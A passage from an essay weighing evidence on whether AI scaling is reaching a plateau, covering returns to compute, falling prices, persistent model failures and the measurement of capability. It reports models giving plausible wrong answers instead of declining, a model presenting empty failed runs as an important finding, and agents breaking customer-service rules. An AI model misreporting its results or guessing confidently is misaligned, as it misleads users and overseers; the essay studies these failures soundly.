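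A floor can also distort the exponent. The table uses the invented series again, with a floor of 0.5 and a reducible loss that halves with every tenfold increase in compute. It compares the exponent of the reducible loss with the exponent an analyst would calculate without a floor.

| Compute | Total loss | Exponent for the latest tenfold step, ignoring the floor | Exponent for the reducible loss |
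|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | | |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

An analyst who ignored the floor on loss would conclude that returns were collapsing. Ord notes that the loss curve in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and he takes the bend to mean that returns are even worse than a power law implies. But a floor would produce the same bend. Researchers now often include a floor when they fit such curves, as Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) do in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*.

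This objection shows that halving total loss is a bad test, but it doesn't establish that returns are good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, subtracts the floor and still describes the exponent as small in many language-model experiments, so large increases in compute may reduce loss only modestly. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) uses an exponent of 0.063 for the loss above the floor. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 60,000 times the compute, compared with only 10 times at the invented exponent of 0.30. The compute actually needed depends on the floor, which no one has measured.

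### Better algorithms and falling prices

Better algorithms add to the gains from more compute. Ord cites Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these raised "effective compute" about twelvefold a year. At that rate a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years, compared with about twelve and a half with better algorithms alone.

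Ord doesn't think better algorithms rescue the scaling curve. They cut the compute needed at every point on it by the same factor without changing its shape, so the next gain still takes many times more compute than the last. Computer scientists would not usually count a constant-factor saving as great progress on a hard problem. But a threefold saving that recurs each year compounds, so it can offset the exponential growth in compute and keep the amount needed for each step from rising, provided the savings come quickly enough.

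Lu considers a developer whose physical resources stay the same each year. With no gains in efficiency, five years of accumulated compute would lower the reducible loss by about 11% at Lu's exponent. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, as other researchers estimated it did for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019, the reduction would be about 18%. That improvement is small, which supports Ord's view that progress has relied heavily on growing budgets. But Kaplan argues that better methods have made the compute in a single training run a poor guide to ability, which implies that methods now matter more than Lu's steady savings would suggest.

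Budgets are still growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, and its spending is quadrupling every year. Three more years at that pace would bring its annual spending to about $2.5 trillion. These figures cover all of the company's computing, including serving customers, so they don't show how much a single training run costs. But they help explain why Ord thinks this kind of growth can't continue indefinitely.

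Prices for a given level of performance have fallen faster than Ord assumed. In January 2025 he combined the threefold gain from algorithms with cheaper hardware and expected costs to fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take about five years to get the thousandfold saving needed to bring the expensive o3 run down to what a person would cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. At that rate, the same saving would take about two years and eight months.

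Their most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test at PhD level. In January 2025, an o3 model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. Developers cut costs in several ways at once, including training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a technique called distillation, and teaching models to reason in fewer words. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

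Estimates of how fast costs are falling vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first, but only 32% a quarter two years later. One possible reason is that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Epoch AI adds that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, so they may work less reliably than other models with the same score.

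Falling prices are a strong answer to the worry that advanced AI will remain expensive to use. Epoch AI notes that if the first model able to do some complex job costs $50,000 per job, a tenfold annual price decline would bring that down to $500 in two years. Falling prices are a weaker answer to Ord's point about the frontier, because the price of new abilities when they first appear can keep rising while every older ability gets cheaper.

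### What a gain is worth

*The Scaling Paradox* itself argues that poor returns in loss or test scores may still be good returns in money. A system that could replace more than half of human labour, or bring forward centuries of scientific work, might repay a very large investment. Ord told 80,000 Hours that most academic computer scientists would have ruled out experiments as large as the curves required, whereas companies could afford them. He also allows that models may become good enough to improve their successors, which would change the returns altogether.

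CSET raises the related possibility that a small rise in performance may unlock a valuable or dangerous ability. A model that is right 60% of the time may be useless for a job that needs 95%, and the last few points would be worth more than all the earlier ones. A buyer who needs that job done will care whether the model reaches 95%, not what each point costs on average.

Revenue may not grow this way. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if each tenfold rise in training compute brought only five times the revenue, then after three such rises a company would be spending 1,000 times as much and earning 125 times as much. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, and readers have cited them as evidence that the value of better models keeps pace with their cost. Ord accepts the numbers but thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much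 compute the company can afford.

But if a new ability needs a million times more compute than any company can build, only a better method will make it possible, however valuable it is.

### Ord's clarifications of February 2026

Ord restated his overall view while answering forum readers in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He wrote that all the current ways of scaling compute need exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains, so each can last only for a limited time. He thought that pretraining was already becoming impractical as a way to make models more useful, and that RL and inference would soon follow.

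Returns to scale could run down even if the scaling laws hold, because the next improvement they predict can become too expensive to buy. Ord said he was "generally neutral" on whether the laws would keep holding. He also allowed that new methods might keep arriving as old ones ran out, so that the long-term trend would be many S-shaped curves stacked on top of one another, as he says may be true of Moore's law.

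Ord's central forecast was that scaling would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020. Asked whether its contribution would keep halving with each generation, he said the pattern was more complicated than a constant factor, because pretraining, RL and inference each behave differently. He expected companies to keep scaling all three and to divide their compute according to the gains from each.

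He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and a more noticeable one from 2027, partly because RL still had room to grow. He estimated that RL compute could rise about tenfold before it matched the compute for pretraining. If pretraining takes 100 units and RL takes 10, the total is 110. Multiplying RL by ten raises the total to 200, which is less than double. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total to 1,100, five and a half times as much. If a developer keeps scaling RL, each tenfold increase in RL eventually raises total compute nearly tenfold.

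Ord expects a slowdown because growth in effort will falter. This would differ from stagnation in the strict sense, in which gains stall although effort keeps growing. Telling the two apart would require tracking what developers spend as well as what their models can do. OpenAI's loss fell faster during 2026, which counts against Ord's remark that pretraining was running out of steam, though he questions how the company measured the loss.

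Ord also thinks that benchmark scores now overstate general progress. RL works best where a checker can verify the answer and where companies care enough to train on the task, so models improve most on the tasks that benchmarks tend to cover. He argues that before reasoning models arrived, scores were a better guide to how models did on other work.

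## The view that persistent failures show a plateau

Ord looks at the resources each gain requires, while other critics look at the mistakes that remain. They point out that every generation of language models has invented facts, failed easy questions and changed its answers when a user reworded a request. If models made these mistakes only because they were too small or had trained too little, the huge growth in scale since 2020 should have removed them. It hasn't, so the critics conclude that the method itself has a limit. Testing that conclusion requires evidence about which kinds of mistakes models make, as well as how many.

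### Early versions of the argument

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, gave an early version of this view. The blogger had used each new GPT model almost as soon as it came out and thought that the larger ones mostly did more reliably what the smaller ones could already do occasionally. Small models blundered every few lines, and larger ones went longer before failing, but their failures were just as senseless.

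One GPT-3 text in the essay begins as a near-copy of an encyclopedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. The plot summary becomes a muddled story in which the headmaster, Dumbledore, dies and later appears alive in the hospital wing, and the text ends as a cheerful amateur film review. nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would still produce texts like this, but less often.

The essay compares persistent failures to the overshoot that remains when a sum of smooth waves approximates a square wave. Adding waves brings the curve closer to the square shape at almost every point, but the curve still overshoots next to each jump. The overshoot gets narrower as more waves are added, while its height settles at about 9% of the jump. By this analogy, a failure can become arbitrarily rare without becoming any milder.

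nostalgebraist traced the pattern to the way loss works. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, exactly as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. Training therefore puts much of a model's extra capacity into whatever it predicts worst. The model ends up passable at nearly everything and fully dependable at very little.

A test score also means something different for such a model. A student who gets half of a mathematics test right has probably learned about half of the material. A language model with the same score may be able to solve every problem but fail at random, or it may fail when a question reads "solve for X" and succeed when it reads "find X". In an example from a commenter called janus, GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time from a plain description of the task, 50% of the time with ten worked examples, and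 76% of the time when the request looked like Python documentation, though that last version contained no extra information about how to sort.

That example supports the complaint about unevenness, but it weakens the inference that failures show a limit on what models can do. GPT-3 could sort short lists, but most prompts failed to bring out the ability. nostalgebraist likewise argued at length that prompting tends to underestimate what a model can do, so a failure is poor evidence of inability.

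The essay's predictions have held up unevenly. Its forecast for GPT-4 was about right, as the later evidence on easy questions shows. But nostalgebraist also expected that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it", which is hard to maintain now that models produce new results in research mathematics. When publishing the draft, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed some of its claims, and noted early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on some tasks jumped suddenly at about 100 billion parameters. janus also pointed out that a seemingly basic failure had already shrunk with scale, since GPT-3 had much less trouble than GPT-2 with object permanence, the understanding that things go on existing and stay where they are.

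The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a better-known case for a plateau in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, published in April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4 appeared. He plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, then barely moved with GPT-4 Turbo. Because a score near 100% has little room to rise, Marcus also looked at Connections, a word-grouping puzzle in the *New York Times* that bright people solve about 90% of the time and models of that period mostly failed. GPT-4 did much better on it than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but two versions of GPT-4 Turbo were only modestly better than GPT-4. Between five and seven models from different companies had caught up with GPT-4, and none was clearly ahead.

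Marcus then asked whether the problems he had warned about in 2022 had gone away. He concluded that both "hallucinations" (invented facts stated with confidence) and "stupid errors" remained. If they persisted while scores flattened, he wrote, language models might never be dependable enough for wide use, and researchers might need to start over.

He called the flat scores tentative evidence, and they didn't stay flat. The first reasoning models arrived five months later, and the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen faster since then than before. But his point about recurring errors never depended on flat scores, and it is the part of his argument that later critics have kept.

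### Wrong answers in place of refusals

The most detailed evidence for that point comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2024), which tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were base models, and others were trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

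Zhou and colleagues tested the models on five kinds of question: sums with up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities near a given place, science questions, and practical jobs such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They worded each kind in 15 ways. They also used a survey of what people find hard to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it.

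They then sorted the answers into three groups instead of two: correct, wrong and "avoidant". An avoidant answer is one in which the model declines, hedges or produces something that isn't an answer at all. An ordinary task error rate lumps the last two groups together. Invented figures for 100 questions show how much that can hide:

| | Correct | Avoidant | Wrong | Task error rate | Share of failures that are wrong answers |
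|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% |
| Newer model | 60 | 5 | 35 | 40% | 88% |

The newer model's error rate is half the older one's, but a user who believes everything the newer model writes will end up with more false beliefs.

Zhou and colleagues found that newer and larger models answered a greater share of questions correctly than older and smaller ones. They also declined to answer much less often, and GPT-4 almost never did. Plausible wrong answers replaced much of this avoidance. Models did not decline more often as questions got harder, when declining would have been most useful.

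The models also did disappointingly on easy questions. GPT-4 solved problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but most of its gains came on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it still failed some of the simplest ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, after allowing for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science test. The one clear exception to these failures was GPT-4 on science, where its answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

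Human checking didn't make up the difference. In a second study, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, and they accepted wrong ones often enough that only easy sums and a fair range of anagrams, both simple to verify, were safe.

Some of the fall in avoidance comes from comparing later models with raw base models. Base models often ramble or continue a question instead of answering it, and Zhou and colleagues count that as avoidance, so part of the fall reflects less confusion rather than less caution. They do report that when later models avoided a question, they more often admitted ignorance, though not consistently and not often enough to offset the overall fall.

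The study also separates the effect of scale from that of later training. It compares raw and instruction-trained versions of six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models, with the same pretraining in each pair. The instruction-trained versions avoided answering far less often and gave far more wrong answers. Wrong answers also increased with training compute among the raw models, so scale played a part, but much of the change came from the later training, in which developers had usually penalized answers that hedged. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the goals of training are more to blame than the method, since developers got the behavior they were aiming for and might get a different one by, for example, rewarding a model for declining at the right moments.

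Their data end with GPT-4 in 2023, and they left out models that use outside tools or more sophisticated reasoning techniques.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect invented facts to survive several generations of improvement. It considers separately where invented facts come from and why later training doesn't remove them.

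Invented facts originate in training models to predict text. If nothing in a model's training lets it tell true statements from false ones on some subject, it will sometimes produce false ones. Suppose the training text never gives the birthday of an obscure chemist. After the words "She was born on", real text nearly always continues with a date, so the model with the lowest loss spreads its probability over all the days of the year. It then prints one of them and is almost certainly wrong. A model that put more probability on "an unknown date" than real text justifies would have a higher loss. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by two of the same researchers, had already argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

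Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. If they deducted three points, the threshold would be 75%.

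Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right. Another knows 70 and declines to answer the rest. Both score 70%, but the first has given 30 wrong answers and the second none. A company that chooses between them by score has no reason to prefer the second. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and MMLU-Pro. It also notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, which also pushes models toward guessing.

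This account partly supports the critics, because it explains why the same kind of failure would return in model after model while average scores climbed. But it gives a different cause from the one they infer. If Kalai and colleagues are right, invented facts persist largely because developers keep optimising for tests that reward them, and changing how the most influential tests are scored would make such errors less common.

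Some tests now penalize serious factual errors heavily. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark in which a submission with such an error, for example an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. A gap that large would be odd if both models had reached the same fixed limit.

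### Easy questions after GPT-4

Critics who claim that scale doesn't remove simple mistakes often cite tests that models have nearly saturated. But when a model scores 95% on a grade-school mathematics test, some of its other answers are marked wrong only because the answer key is faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed or corrected the faulty questions in samples from fifteen older tests, so that every remaining error was the model's own. They then tested 24 models that were current in January 2025.

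The models still made real mistakes. Most models failed a question about someone who couldn't find a spoon, stirred their coffee with a pen and regretted it "because it got full of ink". Asked what "it" was, they picked the pen instead of the coffee.

More capable models generally made fewer such mistakes, however. The average rate across the kinds of test ranged from 11.09% for Mistral Small to 0.75% for OpenAI's o1 on its highest setting. Between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart, it fell from 1.83% to 1.08%. o1 made no mistakes on ten of the fifteen tests, which is close to the error-free range of easy questions that Zhou and colleagues had looked for in earlier models. A perfect score on 200 questions doesn't prove that a model never makes mistakes, since a model with a true error rate of 1.5% would get one about one time in twenty. But it is far better than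 getting fewer than 60% of the easiest questions right.

Newer models weren't better on every test. On one of the reading tests, o3-mini got 35 of 164 questions wrong, while the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got 3 wrong.

Vendrow and colleagues also found some narrow, strange errors. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no such trouble. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already exact. When asked how many 6-seat buses 4,422 pupils would need, it answered 738 instead of 737, explaining that a school can't hire a fraction of a bus. On problems designed to have prime answers, it made this error 20% of the time.

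These habits belonged to particular models, so simple mistakes persisted, but the specific mistakes changed from model to model. Vendrow and colleagues suggest that they persist because researchers tend to stop using a test once scores reach 90 to 95% and move on to a harder one, which leaves developers little incentive to fix the last few errors.

In October 2025, Marín's *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* made a more dramatic claim of a ceiling. It reports that accuracy on MMLU mathematics questions stayed at 19 to 20% as models grew 240-fold, even though their loss fell by 31%. If this held generally, it would strongly support the critics, because models would be getting better at prediction without gaining knowledge.

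The design is too weak to support that conclusion. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with at most 30 billion parameters, and used 250 questions. Every model scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-choice test. A test on which every model does worse than chance is either too hard for all of them or has a problem in how their answers are read, and in either case it can't show where larger models stop improving. In another of the paper's experiments, two OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU questions, which matches 8 and 7 right answers out of 16.

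Later models exceeded the supposed ceiling. In Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned set of 268 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B got 28 wrong and o1 got 1 wrong. Marín's paper presents its results as limits of the models it tested and leaves open whether they apply to others.

### Doing the same task twice

Newer models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. A useful question about an agent is whether it will succeed again tomorrow on a task it managed today. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Princeton group, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

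Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times, using tasks from two sets. GAIA has 165 research-style tasks that involve browsing and files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers kept only the 26 tasks whose answer keys another team had verified. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how confident they were.

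Their measure of consistency shows what an average score leaves out. If p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task has a consistency score of 1, one that succeeds on four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time and still differ in consistency. An agent that always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 scores 1, while an agent that completes each task four times out of five scores 0.36. A manager can give the first agent its 80 tasks and the rest to someone else, but has to check everything the second agent does.

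Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The three companies' models clustered together, which Rabanser and colleagues call an industry-wide plateau. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models were still sensitive to superficial rewording, although the latest did modestly better.

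This is the best recent evidence for the critics, but part of it comes from how consistency is scored. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If its successor completes the task four times out of five, the score drops to 0.36, although the successor is more useful. As models begin to solve harder tasks some of the time, this effect lowers consistency and can cancel real gains elsewhere. It may also explain part of small models' advantage, since they fail more tasks every time.

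The overall score also had limited room to rise. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures. It sensibly leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. But some of the clearest progress was in safety, where the newest leading models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. A wrong charge or refund was the most common violation in every generation, but it became less frequent.

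Agents also became better at judging how likely they were to succeed overall, but on GAIA some of the latest models were worse than earlier ones at telling which particular answers were wrong. The exact sizes of these trends are uncertain because Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations.

Other tests that repeat the same task find similar gaps. *Beyond accuracy*, a study from July 2026, ran twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Several made no errors when they finished the job but failed outright on another run. A single completed run would have placed them among the best. OpenAI says, according to IBTimes UK, that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy per attempt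 could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got them right four times out of five.

### Paid and professional work

Most work, unlike test questions, has no answer key. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In a first attempt in February, models failed every task that researcher Anson Ho gave them from his own job.

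A larger round followed in October 2026, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked each piece of work against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

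Some of the mistakes were failures of judgment more than of skill. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those empty runs as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but drew a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. In general, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work.

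In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again reported on six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. None met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the index rates them about equally. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

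A model's tendency to rate its own weak draft above a stronger one matters more than an ordinary mistake. An imperfect model can get better results by producing several drafts, or reviewing its own, and keeping the best, but only if something can recognise the best draft. A model that misjudges drafts in this way will gain much less from extra computing time than its test scores suggest.

The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression of the same period. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents can complete freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent gets credit only if judges consider its result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

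In that first round, according to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The best agent's failure rate has since dropped from 97.5% to 58.7% of projects. So scores can improve quickly on a test that requires professional quality, and a demanding standard alone doesn't explain why Epoch found no passes.

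The small number of tasks explains some of the difference between the two studies. An agent with a 21% chance of passing each of 11 unrelated tasks would fail all of them about 7% of the time, so GPT-6 Astra's results in the two studies are only just compatible. An agent with a 41% chance, like Fable 5.2, would fail every task in a set of that size only about 0.3% of the time, so Epoch's tasks must be harder for models than typical freelance work, or its standard must be stricter.

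Epoch's method also selects for tasks that models fail. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If solved tasks are removed, the set will contain only tasks that models fail, however many they have solved. Counting only passes also misses partial gains. The best average score rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, which is an improvement if the tasks were much the same, but the number of passes stayed at zero.

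Anthropic's own tests also showed progress alongside persistent failures. Teams of specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, on scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report that, like its predecessors, the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. Graders nevertheless estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

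### From a lasting failure to a limit

Whether the same kinds of error recur depends on how broadly one defines them. "Invents facts" and "makes silly mistakes" are so broad that a model would have to be nearly perfect to avoid them, and critics are right that every generation has failed in these ways. Narrower kinds of error, such as GPT-2's trouble with object permanence and early models' mistakes in easy arithmetic, have often disappeared. A critic who always describes the remaining errors in the broadest terms will see a plateau in any technology that still makes mistakes.

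The weaker step is the claim that scale would have removed these errors if they were only a matter of degree. Suppose a model invents a source in 16% of its answers and each new generation halves the rate. The rate would be 2% after three generations and 0.25% after six. Users would still find invented sources every year, even though the errors were only a matter of degree. Now suppose the rate fell from 16% to 8% and then stuck at 7% while developers kept multiplying their effort. Users would also keep finding invented sources, but this time there would be a real plateau. Because the failure persists in both cases, its persistence alone can't show whether there is a plateau.

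Failure rates can show whether models have reached a plateau, and the trends differ by kind of failure. Simple errors on cleaned tests and violations of an airline's rules became much rarer. On the Remote Labor Index, the failure rate for whole projects is falling fast from a very high level. Consistency between attempts has improved little, even after allowing for the way Rabanser and colleagues measure it. If some kinds of failure have reached a plateau, they are more likely to be inconsistency and poor judgment in open-ended work than errors on easy questions or factual slips.

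Anyone who concludes that "the method" has a limit also has to define the method. If it means only making base models bigger, the critics have a good case. Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that prediction alone will keep producing invented facts, and some of the largest recent gains came from RL and written-out reasoning. nostalgebraist complained in 2021 that a model couldn't abandon a bad argument once it had started writing one, whereas a model that works through a problem before answering can change course. If the method means language models in general, with whatever training developers add, the critics' case is much weaker, because a new kind of training overcame several failures that they expected to be permanent.

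Even so, a falling error rate is less valuable to users than it looks on a chart. Suppose a lawyer spends 5 minutes checking each citation in a brief and would lose 10 hours over a false one that slipped through. Checking saves time on average as long as more than about 0.8% of the citations are false. A new model that cuts the rate from 10% to 1% makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the lawyer still has to check every citation.

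## The view that no existing scale can show a plateau

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay published in August on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no sound unit for the vertical axis of a progress chart. Lewis says existing measures can put models in roughly the right order but don't show whether one improvement was bigger than another. Claims that AI is "hitting the wall" or "improving exponentially" depend on the sizes of the improvements, so Lewis thinks today's measures support neither. Pachocki, Ord and the critics of recurring failures disagree about how much language models have improved, but they all assume that some chart can show the size of an improvement.

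### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race show who beat whom, but the gap between first and second might be a tenth of a second or a minute. An interval scale also has equal steps, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. Changing the unit or moving the zero doesn't affect these comparisons. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and on both scales the second rise is twice the first. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to call one value twice another. Lengths work this way, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

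Saying that progress is slowing means comparing the sizes of successive gains. Suppose three models released a year apart score 1, 3 and 4. The gains are 2 and 1, so progress appears to have slowed. But if the scores are only ordinal, an analyst can replace them with any numbers in the same order. Cubing them gives 1, 27 and 64, with gains of 26 and 37, so progress appears to have sped up.

Even an ordinal measure can detect a complete halt in progress, as long as the test isn't saturated, because successive models that are equally able stay equal under any change of scale. Lewis's argument applies to the other kind of stagnation, in which gains continue but slow sharply.

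### One set of scores, several trends

Real test scores raise the same difficulty. Suppose three generations of a model correctly answer 90%, 95% and 97.5% of the questions on a test. The table shows the same results in several units. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds | Questions per mistake |
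|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 10% | 2.20 | | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 5% | 2.94 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 3.66 | 0.72 | 40 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the second gain in percentage points is half the first. The error rate halves each time, and the log-odds of a correct answer rise by almost the same amount at each step, so progress looks steady on those two scales. The number of questions per mistake rises by 10 and then by 20, so progress has accelerated on that scale.

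The scores don't determine which of these units is right. Lewis suggests that the choice depends on the job. For an autopilot, the last few errors matter most. For making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and a higher rate would only add to that.

Some results would look much the same on any ordinary scale. If the third model had scored 95.1%, it would have gained 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.02 in log-odds, and it would still make a mistake about every 20 questions. Only a bizarre scale would show that as healthy progress. Lewis accepts that some scales are plainly worse than others, and that capability is closer to linear in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than in the index raised to the 250th power. But a scale can be better than an absurd alternative and still be too inaccurate to compare modest changes of pace, which most arguments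 about AI progress are about.

### From a score to an ability

Lewis describes two steps between a measurement and what people want to know. A mathematics test score is evidence of how good someone is at answering questions of that kind, which in turn is evidence of how good they are at mathematics. Ranking people requires only that each step be fairly reliable, but measuring how far apart they are requires both steps to be almost exact. If one student gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

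An earlier essay that Lewis builds on, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of the 300 problems than the last one, its score rises 20 points. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have gained one missing skill that all 60 problems required. Combining many benchmarks may not remove such distortions, because benchmarks resemble one another. The essay's rough guess is that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

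Some measures have proper units but measure something other than capability. Elo ratings, which began in chess, translate into chances of winning, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent wins about 64% of the time. But the best chess programs never lose to people, and it would be odd to call them infinitely better at chess. Loss also has a proper unit, bits per token. Lewis compares loss to a person's reaction time or vocabulary, which can be measured precisely but are only loosely related to intelligence. Going from 2,000 to 3,000 words improves someone's command of a language far more than going from 30,000 to 31,000. Similarly, the same fall in loss may mean different things at different levels, as Pachocki also believes.

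### How the ECI gets its spacing

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have taken only some of them, so Epoch estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. In the form that Lewis gives, the equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale. The discrimination, α, sets how sharply scores rise as models get better. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, the test picks up small differences between models near that level and almost none elsewhere, so its α is high. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function,

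σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

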